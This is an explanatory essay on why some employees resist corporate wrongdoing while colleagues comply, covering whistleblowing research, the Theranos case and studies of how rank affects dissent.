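# Why some employees resisted corporate wrongdoing when most colleagues complied

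## What counts as resisting, and how many people do it?

Employees resist corporate wrongdoing when they learn that their employer is breaking the law, endangering the public or deceiving its customers, and decide not to go along with it. Some object to a manager, some refuse a task, some resign, and a few go to a regulator or a newspaper. Most research on the subject is called whistleblowing research. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, note that scholars usually trace the field to civic and worker campaigns in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. The first books collected the stories of individual whistleblowers. Since the 1980s a US federal agency, the Merit Systems Protection Board, has run large surveys of government employees, and psychologists have run laboratory experiments.

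Employees often know about wrongdoing in their organisation. At the blood-testing company Theranos, for instance, many laboratory staff saw the same unreliable results, but only a few reported the problem. To explain why those few acted differently, a study has to distinguish people who reported the problem from those who knew and carried on, and both groups from those who never knew.

### The terms

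A *resister* is an employee who knows of wrongdoing at work and objects, refuses to take part, resigns over it or reports it. A *complying peer* is a colleague who knows comparable facts and keeps doing the work without effective objection. An objection can count as effective even if it changes nothing, as is the case for many resisters, but complaining over lunch and then signing the form doesn't count. Someone who never learned the facts belongs in neither group.

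*Whistleblowing* is disclosing wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. It is internal if that person sits inside the organisation, and external if the disclosure goes to regulators, police or the press. This is close to the definition that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in 1985 and that *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) adopts. Their definition excludes an employee who tells a spouse about fraud, because the spouse can't act on it, and an investigative journalist, who was never a member of the organisation. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) counts only voluntary disclosures to an outside body, which excludes complaints to one's own manager or to human resources. The broader definition is more useful for comparing resisters with complying peers, because so much resistance stays inside the organisation.

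*Principled dissent* is broader than whistleblowing and covers any effort to protest or change a practice on moral grounds: criticism, refusal, reporting, and resignation with reasons given. Someone who leaves because of the wrongdoing but cites family reasons is still a resister, but not a dissenter. *Moral courage* means acting to stop a moral violation despite expecting personal harm. Fischer and colleagues treat whistleblowing as a special case of moral courage that takes place inside an organisation, whereas moral courage often means stepping in when one person mistreats another. But some whistleblowing takes no courage, as when a compliance officer reports an irregularity and their employer thanks them for it.

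### From doubt to disclosure

Private doubt is the mildest response, but it isn't resistance by itself, because employees who comply also have doubts, sometimes serious ones. Resistance begins with internal objection, which means raising the concern with a colleague responsible for the practice, a supervisor or an ombudsperson. Refusing a task goes further, because the employee withholds work and a manager has to respond. Quiet resignation is the next step, and it ends the employee's own part in the wrongdoing but doesn't change anyone else's. The strongest form is reporting the wrongdoing outside the organization, because the employer no longer controls how the matter is handled.

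This order reflects how far a person breaks with the employer, not how much the person loses or how much the act achieves. A quiet resignation can mean losing a salary while removing one of the few critics in the office, whereas a well-placed internal objection might end the practice quickly. The same person also tends to move through several of these forms. Fischer and colleagues note that most whistleblowers first raise the concern internally and go outside only as a last resort, after the internal report has failed. Whether anyone has to go further therefore depends partly on how the employer responds to the first complaint.

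### Four parts of the decision

In 1985 Janelle Dozier and Marcia Miceli broke the decision to blow the whistle into six steps, building on Bibb Latané and John Darley's research into why bystanders do or don't help in emergencies. In their model, an employee blows the whistle only after becoming aware of the wrongdoing, deciding that it deserves action, feeling responsible for correcting it, knowing of at least one possible response, choosing the most suitable one, and judging that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Fischer and colleagues reduce the six steps to four. They combine becoming aware of the wrongdoing with deciding that it deserves action, because people form moral judgements so quickly that separating the two makes little sense. They also combine knowing of a response with choosing one, mostly for simplicity.

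The decision to resist starts with noticing something and judging it to be wrong. An engineer at a maker of medical pumps might see that several failed tests are missing from a report to the regulator, but assume that someone re-ran them or that the regulator doesn't require them, and say nothing with a clear conscience. Employees may also honestly disagree about whether something is wrong. Fischer and colleagues give the example of Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Even after his disclosures, 40% of Americans in a Pew Research Center poll thought it acceptable for the government to monitor citizens' communications. Some of Snowden's colleagues presumably agreed, and so saw nothing to report.

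An engineer who sees a wrong may still not take responsibility for it, because a dozen people received the same report, some of them more senior, and any of them could speak up. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The more people witness an emergency, the less likely each one is to help. Fischer and colleagues expect something similar at work, although people deciding whether to blow the whistle usually have more time to think than people in an emergency. They also point to moral disengagement, the mental habits that let people set aside their own standards. The engineer can call the omission "data cleaning", or decide that whoever gave the order is to blame.

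The engineer must then choose how to respond, and may see no option worth trying if the only channel for raising concerns runs through the manager who removed the tests. Loyalty also affects this choice, because whistleblowing sets the interests of outsiders against those of colleagues. When a practice looks dubious but not blatantly wrong, going to the regulator can seem out of proportion. An engineer who rules that out and has already talked to the manager has no options left.

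Last, the engineer weighs the consequences of reporting against those of staying silent. Employers fire whistleblowers or block their careers, and colleagues shun them; some whistleblowers suffer depression or lose sleep. Staying silent brings guilt and self-blame, but Fischer and colleagues judge these harms to be typically smaller. An employee can therefore stay silent despite seeing the wrong, feeling responsible, and knowing whom to call.

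"First" and "last" are only a convenience here, because Fischer and colleagues follow later revisions of the model in dropping the fixed order. Someone with a vague suspicion may weigh the costs of reporting before deciding whether to look for proof. Someone else may accept responsibility, fail to think of a remedy, and then decide that it was never their problem, because that is more comfortable than feeling responsible and helpless. This matters when interviewing complying peers afterwards, because a person who says "It wasn't my job" may have believed that from the start or may have decided it only after failing to find a remedy.

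Fischer and colleagues offer the model as a source of hypotheses rather than a tested account of how employees think. It is useful for showing that two colleagues who both comply may have stopped at quite different steps towards resisting. Being new to the company could help an employee only with noticing the wrongdoing. Savings and another job offer would make the consequences of resisting easier to bear, but they would not help a colleague who sees nothing wrong.

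### How many observers report

Among employees of a US military base who had observed wrongdoing such as mismanagement, safety problems or discrimination, 26% reported it, according to a 2004 study by Near and others that Fischer and colleagues cite. Fischer and colleagues also cite a large 2008 survey of the Australian public sector, in which 39% of those who had witnessed wrongdoing disclosed it. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, a review of the field by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, opens with a 2005 American poll in which 52% of employees who saw co-workers engage in misconduct told someone in authority.

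All three percentages are shares of *observers*, people who say they personally saw wrongdoing, and using any other base can easily mislead. In the American poll, 31% of employees had seen misconduct and 52% of those had reported it, so about 16% of all employees had reported something. That 16% is a poor measure of willingness to report, since the other 69% of the workforce had seen no misconduct. It would also be lower in an honest company than in a crooked one, even if employees in both were equally willing to report. Comparing reporters with the whole staff has the same flaw. If night-shift workers turned up often among the reporters, they might be braver than their colleagues, or they may have seen more fraud because it happened at night.

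Bjørkelo and Bye describe how the Merit Systems Protection Board surveys avoid this problem by asking a sequence of questions. Employees first say whether they have observed, or obtained direct evidence of, any of 18 kinds of wrongdoing in the past twelve months. They then pick the most serious case and say whether they reported it to someone who could act. Their answers are used to classify them as non-observers, silent observers or whistleblowers. Other researchers read out a definition of whistleblowing and ask people whether it describes them. Bjørkelo and Bye object that a "no" could come from either a silent observer or someone who observed no wrongdoing.

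Even the better method misses some of the people who complied. A peer who explained the missing tests away will sincerely answer that they observed no wrongdoing, so the method doesn't count them among the observers. The share who report is therefore probably lower than 26% to 52% among everyone who had the same facts. The range also doesn't show whether soldiers' colleagues are less willing to report than Australian civil servants, because the researchers asked about different kinds of wrongdoing.

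The rates may look high to anyone who knows the subject from famous scandals, where very few people resisted. Much of the difference comes from what counts as a report. In an early US federal survey that Vadera and colleagues discuss, most of the reporting was internal, and more than 78% of the employees who reported something told their immediate supervisor. Telling a supervisor once should count as resisting, but it is a much smaller step than writing to a regulator after the supervisor has said to drop the matter.

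### What people do and what they say they would do

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in a survey, researchers can give everyone the same facts. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange did this in an experiment published in 2012. Each student learned about a study of sensory deprivation that had traumatic effects on those who took part. The experimenter then asked the student to write a message recommending the study to future participants, using words such as "exciting", an example that Fischer and Gollwitzer give. The student could write the message or refuse. The student could also use a form from a research ethics committee, available nearby, which stated that researchers must protect participants from anxiety, stress and humiliation. A student who thought the study broke those norms could tick a box and put the form in a mailbox.

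The researchers excluded 11 of the 160 students, who had grown suspicious about the experiment's real purpose. Of the remaining 149, 77% complied (about 115 students), 14% refused (about 21), and 9% reported the experimenter to the committee (about 13). When the researchers described the situation to a separate group of 138 people and asked what they would do, only 4% said they would comply.

The gap between 4% and 77% is the experiment's best-known result, and it is a reason to be cautious when outsiders say confidently that they would have spoken up. The low stakes deserve as much attention. The students had no salary to lose, the experimenter had no power over their careers, and reporting took only ticking a box and walking a few steps to a mailbox. Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for silence at work, can hardly account for most of that 77%. Many of them must have been stopped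 earlier in the decision, perhaps because they didn't see the request as wrong or assumed the experimenter was responsible for it. The researchers found no significant differences in personality or background between those who complied, refused and reported, though with 13 reporters they could have detected only large ones.

Compliance can be much lower than 77%. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Defying unjust authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, in fact an actor, each time that person failed a trial. Only 30% followed the commands, and the majority refused at some point as the hostility grew. The two tasks differ in several ways, so we can only guess why the results differ. One plausible reason is that the victim in the 2010 experiment was a particular person being insulted, while the victims in 2012 were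 strangers who had not yet signed up. Another is that an escalating series gives participants a new chance to stop at each step. Employees who falsify a report for unknown customers are closer to the 2012 students on both counts.

The gap is a problem for the research because much of it relies on what people say they would do. In a scenario study, participants read about a case of wrongdoing and rate how likely they would be to report it. These studies are cheap, and researchers can vary the details at will. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) examined, among other questions, how closely such ratings relate to conduct. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and covers 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention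 to blow the whistle than with doing it. The predictors also differed. For example, threats of retaliation were associated with weaker intentions but were unrelated to actual reporting.

Fischer and Gollwitzer list the factors that reached a correlation of at least 0.10 with actual reporting, which is a low bar. Reporters were more often women, had longer tenure, performed better and liked their jobs more. Employees were also more likely to report when the wrongdoing was serious, when the organisation's climate favoured reporting and, surprisingly, when they felt little support from their supervisor. Each of these results rests on only two to six studies. Fischer and Gollwitzer still called the 2005 meta-analysis the most comprehensive evidence available in 2023, which suggests that the field has been slow to gather data on real conduct. Vadera and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2009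 and found mixed results on age, gender, tenure and personal morality. One study, for example, found that managers with stricter moral perceptions were more likely to report minor fraud, except that middle managers with stricter perceptions were less likely to.

Bjørkelo and Bye doubt that intention and action are as far apart as the meta-analysis suggests, because scenario and field studies measure fear of retaliation at different times. In scenario studies, researchers measure it before participants decide what to do. In field studies they measure it afterwards, when some respondents have already reported and experienced the consequences. In one survey from 1984, employees who had reported outside the organisation rated the risk of retaliation higher than any other group, including silent observers. They may have expected retaliation and reported anyway, or they may have learned of the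 risk by suffering retaliation, and the survey data don't show which. A study that measured employees' fear first and then waited to see who resisted would settle the matter, but Bjørkelo and Bye knew of none, and neither did Fischer and Gollwitzer a decade later. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found only two studies that directly compared what people intended with what they did, and Bjørkelo and Bye found no others among the 40 later papers they checked in 2012.

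*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) comes closest to solving this problem. It surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had at some point suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it, and asked the rest whether they would report such a case. Answers were placed on a five-point scale, with a real "no" scored as 1 and a real "yes" as 5. The real cases averaged 2.70, which works out to about 42% reporting, within the range of the other surveys. The imagined cases averaged 3.35. People therefore overrate their readiness to report, but by much less than in the 2012 experiment.

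Oelrich's main finding conflicts with part of the 2005 result. Fear of retaliation was associated with less reporting in real cases, and its estimated effect was four times as large there as in imagined ones (−0.32 against −0.08). Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which puts every real case at one end of the scale or the other and so inflates the coefficients. In a second analysis that treats both outcomes as yes or no, the difference holds under one way of sorting the imagined answers but disappears under another. Bjørkelo and Bye's point about timing also applies, since people who kept quiet have a reason to remember being afraid. Still, a larger effect in real cases makes sense, because retaliation is easier to discount when the situation is imagined.

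Oelrich's results on personal characteristics are closer to the older lesson. Older employees were more likely to say that they would report, but no more likely to have done so. Rank, tenure and gender made no significant difference to either. This is only weak evidence that they have no effect, because the analysis of real decisions included just 215 people and could have missed a modest effect of rank or tenure.

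## Who resisted at Theranos, and how did they differ from colleagues who stayed?

Surveys such as Oelrich's can count who reported and who kept quiet, but they rarely record what any one person saw. Accounts from Theranos employees provide that detail. Only a handful have publicly explained their actions, but several testified under oath and were cross-examined, and they were mostly describing the same machines in the same year or so.

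### The company and the fraud

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, promising to run blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick instead of tubes drawn from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner at the time, joined in 2009 and later became president. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that reviewed the case, the company developed 300 small-sample tests, but only 12 ran on its own device, the Edison. The laboratory ran others on machines from outside manufacturers, some of which it had modified. Theranos began selling tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013, although the Edison kept failing accuracy checks. Holmes and Balwani falsely led investors to believe that drug companies had validated the technology and that the US military was using it in the field. Reporting by the Wall Street Journal and a federal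 inspection exposed the problems in late 2015, and the company shut down in 2018. One jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, and another convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups. The judge sentenced Balwani to 155 months in prison and Holmes to 135. Holmes's term has since fallen to 123 months, according to Bower (2026) in *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath*. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, gives August 2027 as the date of the reported move.

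### What the laboratory staff could see

Before testing a patient's blood, a laboratory associate had to run a quality control, a sample whose concentration is already known. The machine should return a value within an acceptable range of that concentration. If it doesn't, there's little reason to trust its patient results.

Controls on the Edison failed often. Prosecutors showed jurors an internal chart from March 2014 in which roughly 25% of them had failed. O'Brien's *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns* reports testimony that controls rarely failed on commercial machines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. When a control failed on the Edison, employees sometimes deleted up to two of the test's six data points as outliers, which could make the control pass. The laboratory had no definition of an outlier, and nobody was responsible for deciding what counted as one.

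Employees didn't need a doctorate to worry about the device's accuracy. Balwani argued on appeal that a junior employee should not have been allowed to give opinions on it. The Ninth Circuit responded with a comparison from the trial judge: anyone who sees several toasters of the same model keep burning bread can conclude that something is wrong with the model.

But an employee could also see the same facts as innocent. Laboratories do sometimes discard extreme outliers, and Holmes's lawyer showed jurors calibration tables in which Theranos had disclosed its deletions. A device that failed its control was not supposed to process patient samples until someone fixed the problem. Someone who wanted to believe in the company could see each failure as the safety check working, though that is harder to believe when a quarter of the checks fail.

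### Four people who objected

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, aged 22, straight from a degree at Berkeley. She saw Holmes as a role model. Cheung started in research and development. In KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*, she says failure was expected there and nobody minded it. About a month later, patient samples began arriving from a Walgreens in Palo Alto. The failures were much the same as before, but patients were now waiting for the results, and she was up until 3 a.m. trying to get controls to pass.

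That November Cheung told colleagues that the vitamin D control was failing on an Edison, so the laboratory's rules barred her from running a patient's sample. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that Balwani called the performance "beyond unacceptable" in an email, that Holmes asked how fast they could resolve the issue, and that an employee then left out some data so that the control appeared to pass. The patient's sample was run on the Edison. Cheung disagreed with the decision. She already had reason to distrust the test, because her own results on the Edison always showed a vitamin D deficiency and her results on conventional machines never did.

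Over the next few months, Cheung took her concerns to colleagues, managers and finally Balwani. She also refused to run a hepatitis C sample on the Edison because she doubted that the chemicals were stable, according to *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts* on the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, a website that publishes and summarises the trial record. Balwani challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question. She quit around April 2014, after six months at the company according to her testimony, or seven according to the interview.

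For at least eight months after leaving Theranos, Cheung didn't take her concerns outside the company, and she looked like any other graduate who had left a first job early. In 2015 John Carreyrou, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, contacted her about his investigation, and she talked to him. Around the same time she complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories.

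Tyler Shultz met Holmes while he was a student at Stanford and changed his major to biology because of her. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, he says that as an intern he saw few red flags and expected to spend his career at Theranos. He joined full-time in 2013 and only then saw a device, which he thought was essentially a pipette on a robotic arm. His team checked whether tests were accurate enough to use. When it tried the syphilis test on employees, about 20% tested positive. In The Stanford Daily's *Theranos whistleblowers reflect on failure of the Silicon Valley 'unicorn'* (2019), he recalls his boss answering that "it's possible" for employees to have caught syphilis. Shultz thought mere possibility was a poor standard for a medical test.

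In April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes five dense paragraphs about the laboratory's testing practices and shared the email with Cheung, according to Bloomberg's *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021). He left the company that year. According to the Boston public radio station WBUR, he was the first person to report Theranos's problems to regulators. He later gave the Wall Street Journal information anonymously, but the company and his family worked out that he was the source.

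Surekha Gangakhedkar, who had worked at Theranos since 2005, managed test development. She reported directly to Holmes and met her several times a week. In late summer 2013, she returned from nearly a month's vacation to learn that the company would soon use its devices on patients, although, by her account, it hadn't fixed the devices' reliability problems. Holmes pressed her to approve tests for the launch. Gangakhedkar also objected to a plan to draw blood from patients' veins at Walgreens, because the company was advertising finger pricks and had not told everyone about the change.

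Gangakhedkar resigned that September and told Holmes why. Holmes answered that she had made a promise to the customer and didn't have much choice, according to O'Brien in *Elizabeth Holmes moved ahead with Walgreens rollout despite internal concerns*. Before leaving, Gangakhedkar printed company documents, in breach of her non-disclosure agreement, because she was "worried that I would be blamed" if the launch went badly. She kept them for eight years. Prosecutors gave her immunity to testify at the 2021 trial because her lawyer had indicated that she would otherwise invoke her right against self-incrimination.

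Adam Rosendorff, a physician who had overseen testing at a children's hospital for five years, became laboratory director in 2013. According to a summary of his testimony in the trade publication MassDevice, he emailed Holmes that August to say that the device was not ready for Walgreens and that he was worried about training and staffing. He went to her because Balwani usually dismissed concerns. When he met Holmes to discuss the accuracy of three tests, he noticed that she was trembling and her knee was tapping. She told him that the company could use conventional equipment at Walgreens, and the launch went ahead.

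Rosendorff then stayed for more than a year, still worried about inaccurate results and feeling pressure to explain them away when doctors and patients complained. He left in late 2014 and later became one of Carreyrou's sources. He is hard to classify as either a resister or a complying peer, because he objected early and to the right person but then directed the laboratory he had objected to. An interviewer in the spring of 2014 could reasonably have concluded that he had complained once and then carried on.

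| Person | Role | Time at Theranos | Outside ties | What they saw | What they did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erika Cheung | Laboratory associate | October 2013 to about April 2014 | None to the board except through Shultz | Failing controls, deleted data | Objected from November 2013, refused a sample, quit, went to the press and CMS in 2015 | Lost her first job; legal threats; surveillance |
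| Tyler Shultz | Intern, then employee validating tests | Full-time 2013 to 2014 | Grandson of a director | Inconsistent results, implausible syphilis rate | Emailed Holmes in April 2014, left, reported to regulators and the press | About $400,000; surveillance; a family rift lasting years |
| Surekha Gangakhedkar | Manager of test development | 2005 to September 2013 | None known | Unsolved reliability problems before launch | Told Holmes, resigned, kept documents, testified in 2021 | Gave up a job of eight years; risk of prosecution |
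| Adam Rosendorff | Laboratory director | 2013 to late 2014 | Earlier career in hospital medicine | Inaccurate tests, complaints from doctors | Warned Holmes in August 2013, stayed, left, then talked to the press | Gave up his post; a long attack on his competence in court |
| Unnamed employee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The failing vitamin D control of November 2013 | Left out data so that the control passed | Unknown |

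### The colleagues who carried on

The employee in the last row faced the same failed control as Cheung, on the same day, and did the opposite. Court reports don't give the employee's name or reasons, but they do include other people's explanations. Management said staff had followed the written procedure, which Cheung disputed. Holmes's lawyers said laboratories recalibrate and correct results all the time, and Cheung agreed. The employee may have believed these explanations, or may have felt pressured by a waiting patient sample and an email from Balwani.

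The closest we have to a record of a complying colleague's reasoning is the response of Shultz's boss, "it's possible," to 20% of the staff testing positive for syphilis. Such a result means that either the staff have a serious epidemic or the test is broken, and "it's possible" lets a manager avoid choosing between them. We know of the remark only from Shultz, who recounted it to an auditorium almost five years after he left, and it may have been a joke.

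Other colleagues testified, but most of them knew less. Daniel Edlin, a senior project manager who mostly reported to Holmes, helped manage the relationship with Walgreens. He told the jury how the company had concealed errors during demonstrations of the device. On cross-examination, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin*, the defence showed that he had little technical knowledge and relied heavily on the company's scientists. He therefore knew that the company was hiding something, but he could assume that the people who understood the machine, including Gangakhedkar and Rosendorff, were content with it.

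Sunil Dhawan, who later also held the title of laboratory director, signed validation reports before the CMS inspection. He had never seen an Edison run a test, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan*. The archive's *Kingshuk Das* records that another director, Lynette Sawyer, worked off-site and told the court she was dissatisfied with the information she got. Neither had information comparable to that of the employees who resisted, so neither is strictly a peer who complied, although a director who signs for a device arguably has some duty to go and look at it.

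Theranos made that kind of ignorance easy because managers discouraged research teams from exchanging information, and barriers hid the devices even from people in the same laboratory. Shultz said most of the company was working towards something it had never seen, but he also called the technology's failure an open secret among employees. Both can be true if the people who knew were mainly those who handled samples. Shultz distinguished between a "carpeted world" of offices and a "tiled world" of laboratories, where people knew how far the products fell short (Skeet, *A Conversation with Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz*).

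Even in the tiled world, staff had reasons to be afraid. Shultz heard that the company had fired employees immediately after they questioned test results. When Theranos sued a group of former employees, it emailed the whole company about the lawsuit. People who acted for the company may have been afraid too. After Cheung left, the head of human resources, Mona Ramamurthy, tried twice to reach her by phone. Cheung testified that she didn't respond partly because Ramamurthy sounded so scared, Courthouse News reports. Holmes denied having pressured laboratory staff, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2021), which covers a day of her testimony. But Gangakhedkar and Rosendorff both testified that she had, and jurors saw emails that supported Gangakhedkar's account.

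### Does any simple explanation fit?

Rank doesn't distinguish the resisters from those who went along. The four resisters ranged from an associate in her first job to the laboratory director, and those who went along included managers as well as whoever deleted the data. The cases of two other laboratory directors support this. Mark Pandori testified that the Edison's controls failed notably more often than those on the equipment he was used to, and he came to question its accuracy. Kingshuk Das joined in March 2016, months after the inspection for which Dhawan had signed reports, and concluded that the device was unsuitable for clinical use. Holmes blamed the laboratory's procedures, but Theranos voided some 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results, with Das in charge of the response to CMS. Das had the same title as Dhawan, but his job was to review the data for a regulator that had already found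 "immediate jeopardy" to patients.

Rank affected how people objected and what answer they got, though the launch went ahead regardless. Gangakhedkar and Rosendorff could raise their concerns with Holmes directly, and she gave them reasons. Cheung got only as far as Balwani, who asked what qualified her to have an opinion.

Rank may also have affected who could safely report problems outside the company. Gangakhedkar had spent years developing the tests and feared that she would be blamed for them, so a letter to a regulator might have become evidence against her. Cheung had much less reason to fear blame, since her work, as Balwani described it on appeal, was scanning barcodes, loading samples and pressing start. This is a guess about Gangakhedkar's motive, because she has explained why she took the documents but not why she kept them to herself. A simpler explanation is that she resigned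 before the launch, so she never saw a patient's result come from a machine that had failed its quality control. She also testified that she did not know of any completed validation of the device.

We can't tell whether **newness** set the resisters apart without knowing how many of their colleagues were also new. Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff had all been in their jobs for about a year or less when they first objected, and only Gangakhedkar had long service. But if three-quarters of the clinical laboratory had arrived within the past year, which is plausible for a company that was hiring for a launch and losing staff quickly, we would expect three newcomers among any four people picked at random. Cheung and Shultz had also both arrived as enthusiasts. By her own account, Cheung "drank the Kool-Aid", and Shultz saw little wrong during his internship. Working on tests meant for patients changed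 their minds, and the prospect of the same work changed Gangakhedkar's after eight years.

**Outside ties** gave Tyler Shultz access to Theranos's leaders that hardly any other laboratory worker had. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, had invested in the company and sat on its board. Through him, Tyler ate Thanksgiving dinner with Holmes and could write to her as someone she knew. Cheung never approached Holmes herself because she thought Tyler had the better chance. Tyler could also go over Holmes's head, and one evening he and Cheung went to dinner at his grandfather's house and told George that the company was misleading him.

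It didn't work, because George Shultz believed Holmes. The family tie then became a source of pressure. Tyler's parents feared Holmes's connections and urged him to leave quietly, and when the company's lawyers came after him, his parents told him to sign whatever the lawyers wanted. His father had to stand between George and Tyler. Tyler has said that his family's rejection was the hardest part. According to Cheung, he and his grandfather were not having dinner together again until about 2018 or 2019. The relationship probably also affected where Tyler reported the fraud. He told Skeet that he wished he had gone straight to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices fraud against investors and was the regulator best placed to act. Skeet thinks Tyler's relationship with his grandfather was part of why he hadn't, but also believes that love for his grandfather drove him to expose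 the fraud.

*$400k And Years Of Harassment* (Mancini) puts the cost of Shultz's resistance at $400,000, which few people in their twenties could find without help. Cheung had no relative on the board, but she still went to the press and the regulator, even though she thought Theranos would sue her for it. A man waited all day in a car outside her new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators, accusing her of stealing trade secrets. Theranos spent more than $150,000 on a private investigator to watch her and Shultz, and she used a burner phone for over a year. Dark Daily reports that Holmes later testified that the threat of litigation was meant to protect trade secrets, and conceded that Cheung's concerns about the technology had proved correct. Cheung's case shows that a powerful family wasn't necessary for resisting, though she had access to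 Shultz's family for one evening and Shultz was a friend who agreed with her.

The Theranos case provides the least evidence about **disposition**, the explanation people turn to most readily. Cheung said in 2019 that she isn't someone who can keep quiet, and a Courthouse News reporter found her calm and firm in her convictions on the witness stand. But she testified seven years after she quit, having already told her story in a documentary and a TED talk, so her manner in court is poor evidence of what she was like at 22. Motives also varied, even between two employees who left over the same device. Cheung has said she only wanted Theranos to stop processing patient samples, while Gangakhedkar spoke of discomfort with the launch and fear for herself.

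The four differed most clearly in how far they went after Holmes or Balwani rejected their objections. Gangakhedkar took hers no further. Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff went to the press, and Shultz and Cheung also went to regulators. Objecting inside the company was fairly common among the people we know about. The Ninth Circuit describes employees who told Holmes and Balwani about the unreliable tests at the time and had their concerns dismissed. Going outside the company was rarer, and Cheung did so partly because of who happened to call her.

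### The employees we don't know about

This evidence comes from people we know about because they spoke up. Carreyrou was looking for employees who thought the tests were unsafe. Prosecutors then had to prove that Holmes knew about the problems, and the best witness for that is someone who told her. A technician who noticed the failures, said nothing and left for another job was no use to either. The list of trial witnesses therefore makes objecting look more common at Theranos than it probably was.

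There is also a bias in the other direction. Skeet writes that many other people at Theranos spoke up and that the company ignored them, shut them down or fired them, contrary to the common assumption that they did nothing. Those people were resisters too, but they are unknown because their objections failed, and often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements on their first day. The famous resisters are remembered partly because they turned out to be right. If engineers had fixed the Edison in 2015, few people would now remember Cheung's complaint, although it would have been just as reasonable when she made it.

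Other employees simply left. When Shultz moved to the validation team, his managers told him that it had quickly shrunk from about 20 people to about eight because its members had been working through the night. Some of those who left the team may have been tired, some may have moved to other teams, and some may have disliked what they were validating. Cheung would be as hard to find as they are if Carreyrou had not contacted her.

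## Are senior people more or less likely to object?

At Theranos, both objectors and those who went along came from several ranks, but these cases are too few to show whether seniority matters in general. In a 1986 essay on principled dissent, the management scholar Jill Graham expected senior people to object more, because they know more about what the organisation is doing, feel more responsible for it, and are safer from punishment. Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson predicted the opposite in *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017). They argued that rising through an organisation strengthens *identification*, the degree to which people treat membership of a group as part of who they are. In their view, people who identify strongly with a company are less likely to see its misconduct as unethical, and so less likely to object.

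Many employees hope for what Graham predicted but don't expect it. Kennedy (2012) surveyed members of organisations for her doctoral dissertation, *Power and Dissent*, and found that 73% said advancing in a hierarchy makes a person more responsible for the organisation's ethics, but only 42% thought power inclines people to act on that responsibility.

Kennedy worked in investment banking before she became an academic. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior* (2017), she recalls feeling that people found it harder to see ethical problems in their groups as they rose. She explains why in the Ethical Systems interview *Why Promotion Is a Moral Hazard*. People who define themselves partly by their company can't easily think badly of it without thinking worse of themselves. Ethical flaws are especially threatening because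 people tend to dismiss incompetence as a fluke but take dishonesty as a sign of what a group is really like. So a senior manager who hears of a dubious practice may first look for a way to justify it or play it down, usually without noticing.

### Three studies of rank

Kennedy and Anderson's first study used answers from 11,162 US federal employees to a 1992 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board. They belonged to five ranks: manual and craft workers, their supervisors, professional and administrative staff, managers, and executives. Executives had 64% lower odds of having reported illegal or wasteful activity than the lowest rank, counting reports made only to family or friends. When Kennedy and Anderson excluded those reports, executives' odds were 47% lower.

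A 64% drop in odds is different from a 64% drop in probability. If 20% of the lowest rank reported something, their odds of reporting would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Cutting those odds by 64% gives 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The 47% reduction would lower the same 20% to about 12%.

A survey can't show that rank caused the difference, so the second study, which Kennedy also describes in her dissertation, was an experiment. Each of 271 participants read about the other members of a group and voted for a leader. The researchers ignored the votes and told some participants, chosen at random, that the group had elected them. They told others that they had received few votes, and a control group that the results would come later. The group then had to choose whether to send another group an honest message or a false one that would earn more money. Before giving an opinion, each participant saw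 messages that appeared to come from the other members, all recommending the same choice, but that the researchers had written in advance. One message in favour of lying included the words "We're here to make money obviously."

When the group favoured lying, 17% of the leaders objected, compared with 38% of the control group and 39% of those with low rank. Kennedy and Anderson put the overall reduction in leaders' odds of dissent at 75%, while the dissertation's analysis gives 65%. Low rank by itself made no difference, which is a little surprising because people often assume that those at the bottom of a hierarchy feel unable to speak. However, nobody in the experiment could lose a job.

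The leaders also objected less when the group favoured honesty, where objecting meant arguing for a lie. Few people dissented in those groups, and the percentages correspond to only one leader and five members of the control group. Still, high rank seems to have made people go along with the group whatever it wanted. The leaders may have identified with the group, but they may also have felt grateful, since they had just learned that its members had elected them. Kennedy acknowledges that the experiment couldn't show whether leaders had adopted the group's values or were merely complying with its wishes.

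Kennedy and Anderson's third study, also an experiment, tested whether higher rank reduces dissent by making people identify more with their group. They report that higher-ranking people identified more with their group, saw its unethical practice as more ethical and so objected less. They concede that the statistical evidence for identification's role (the mediation result) depends on controlling for gender.

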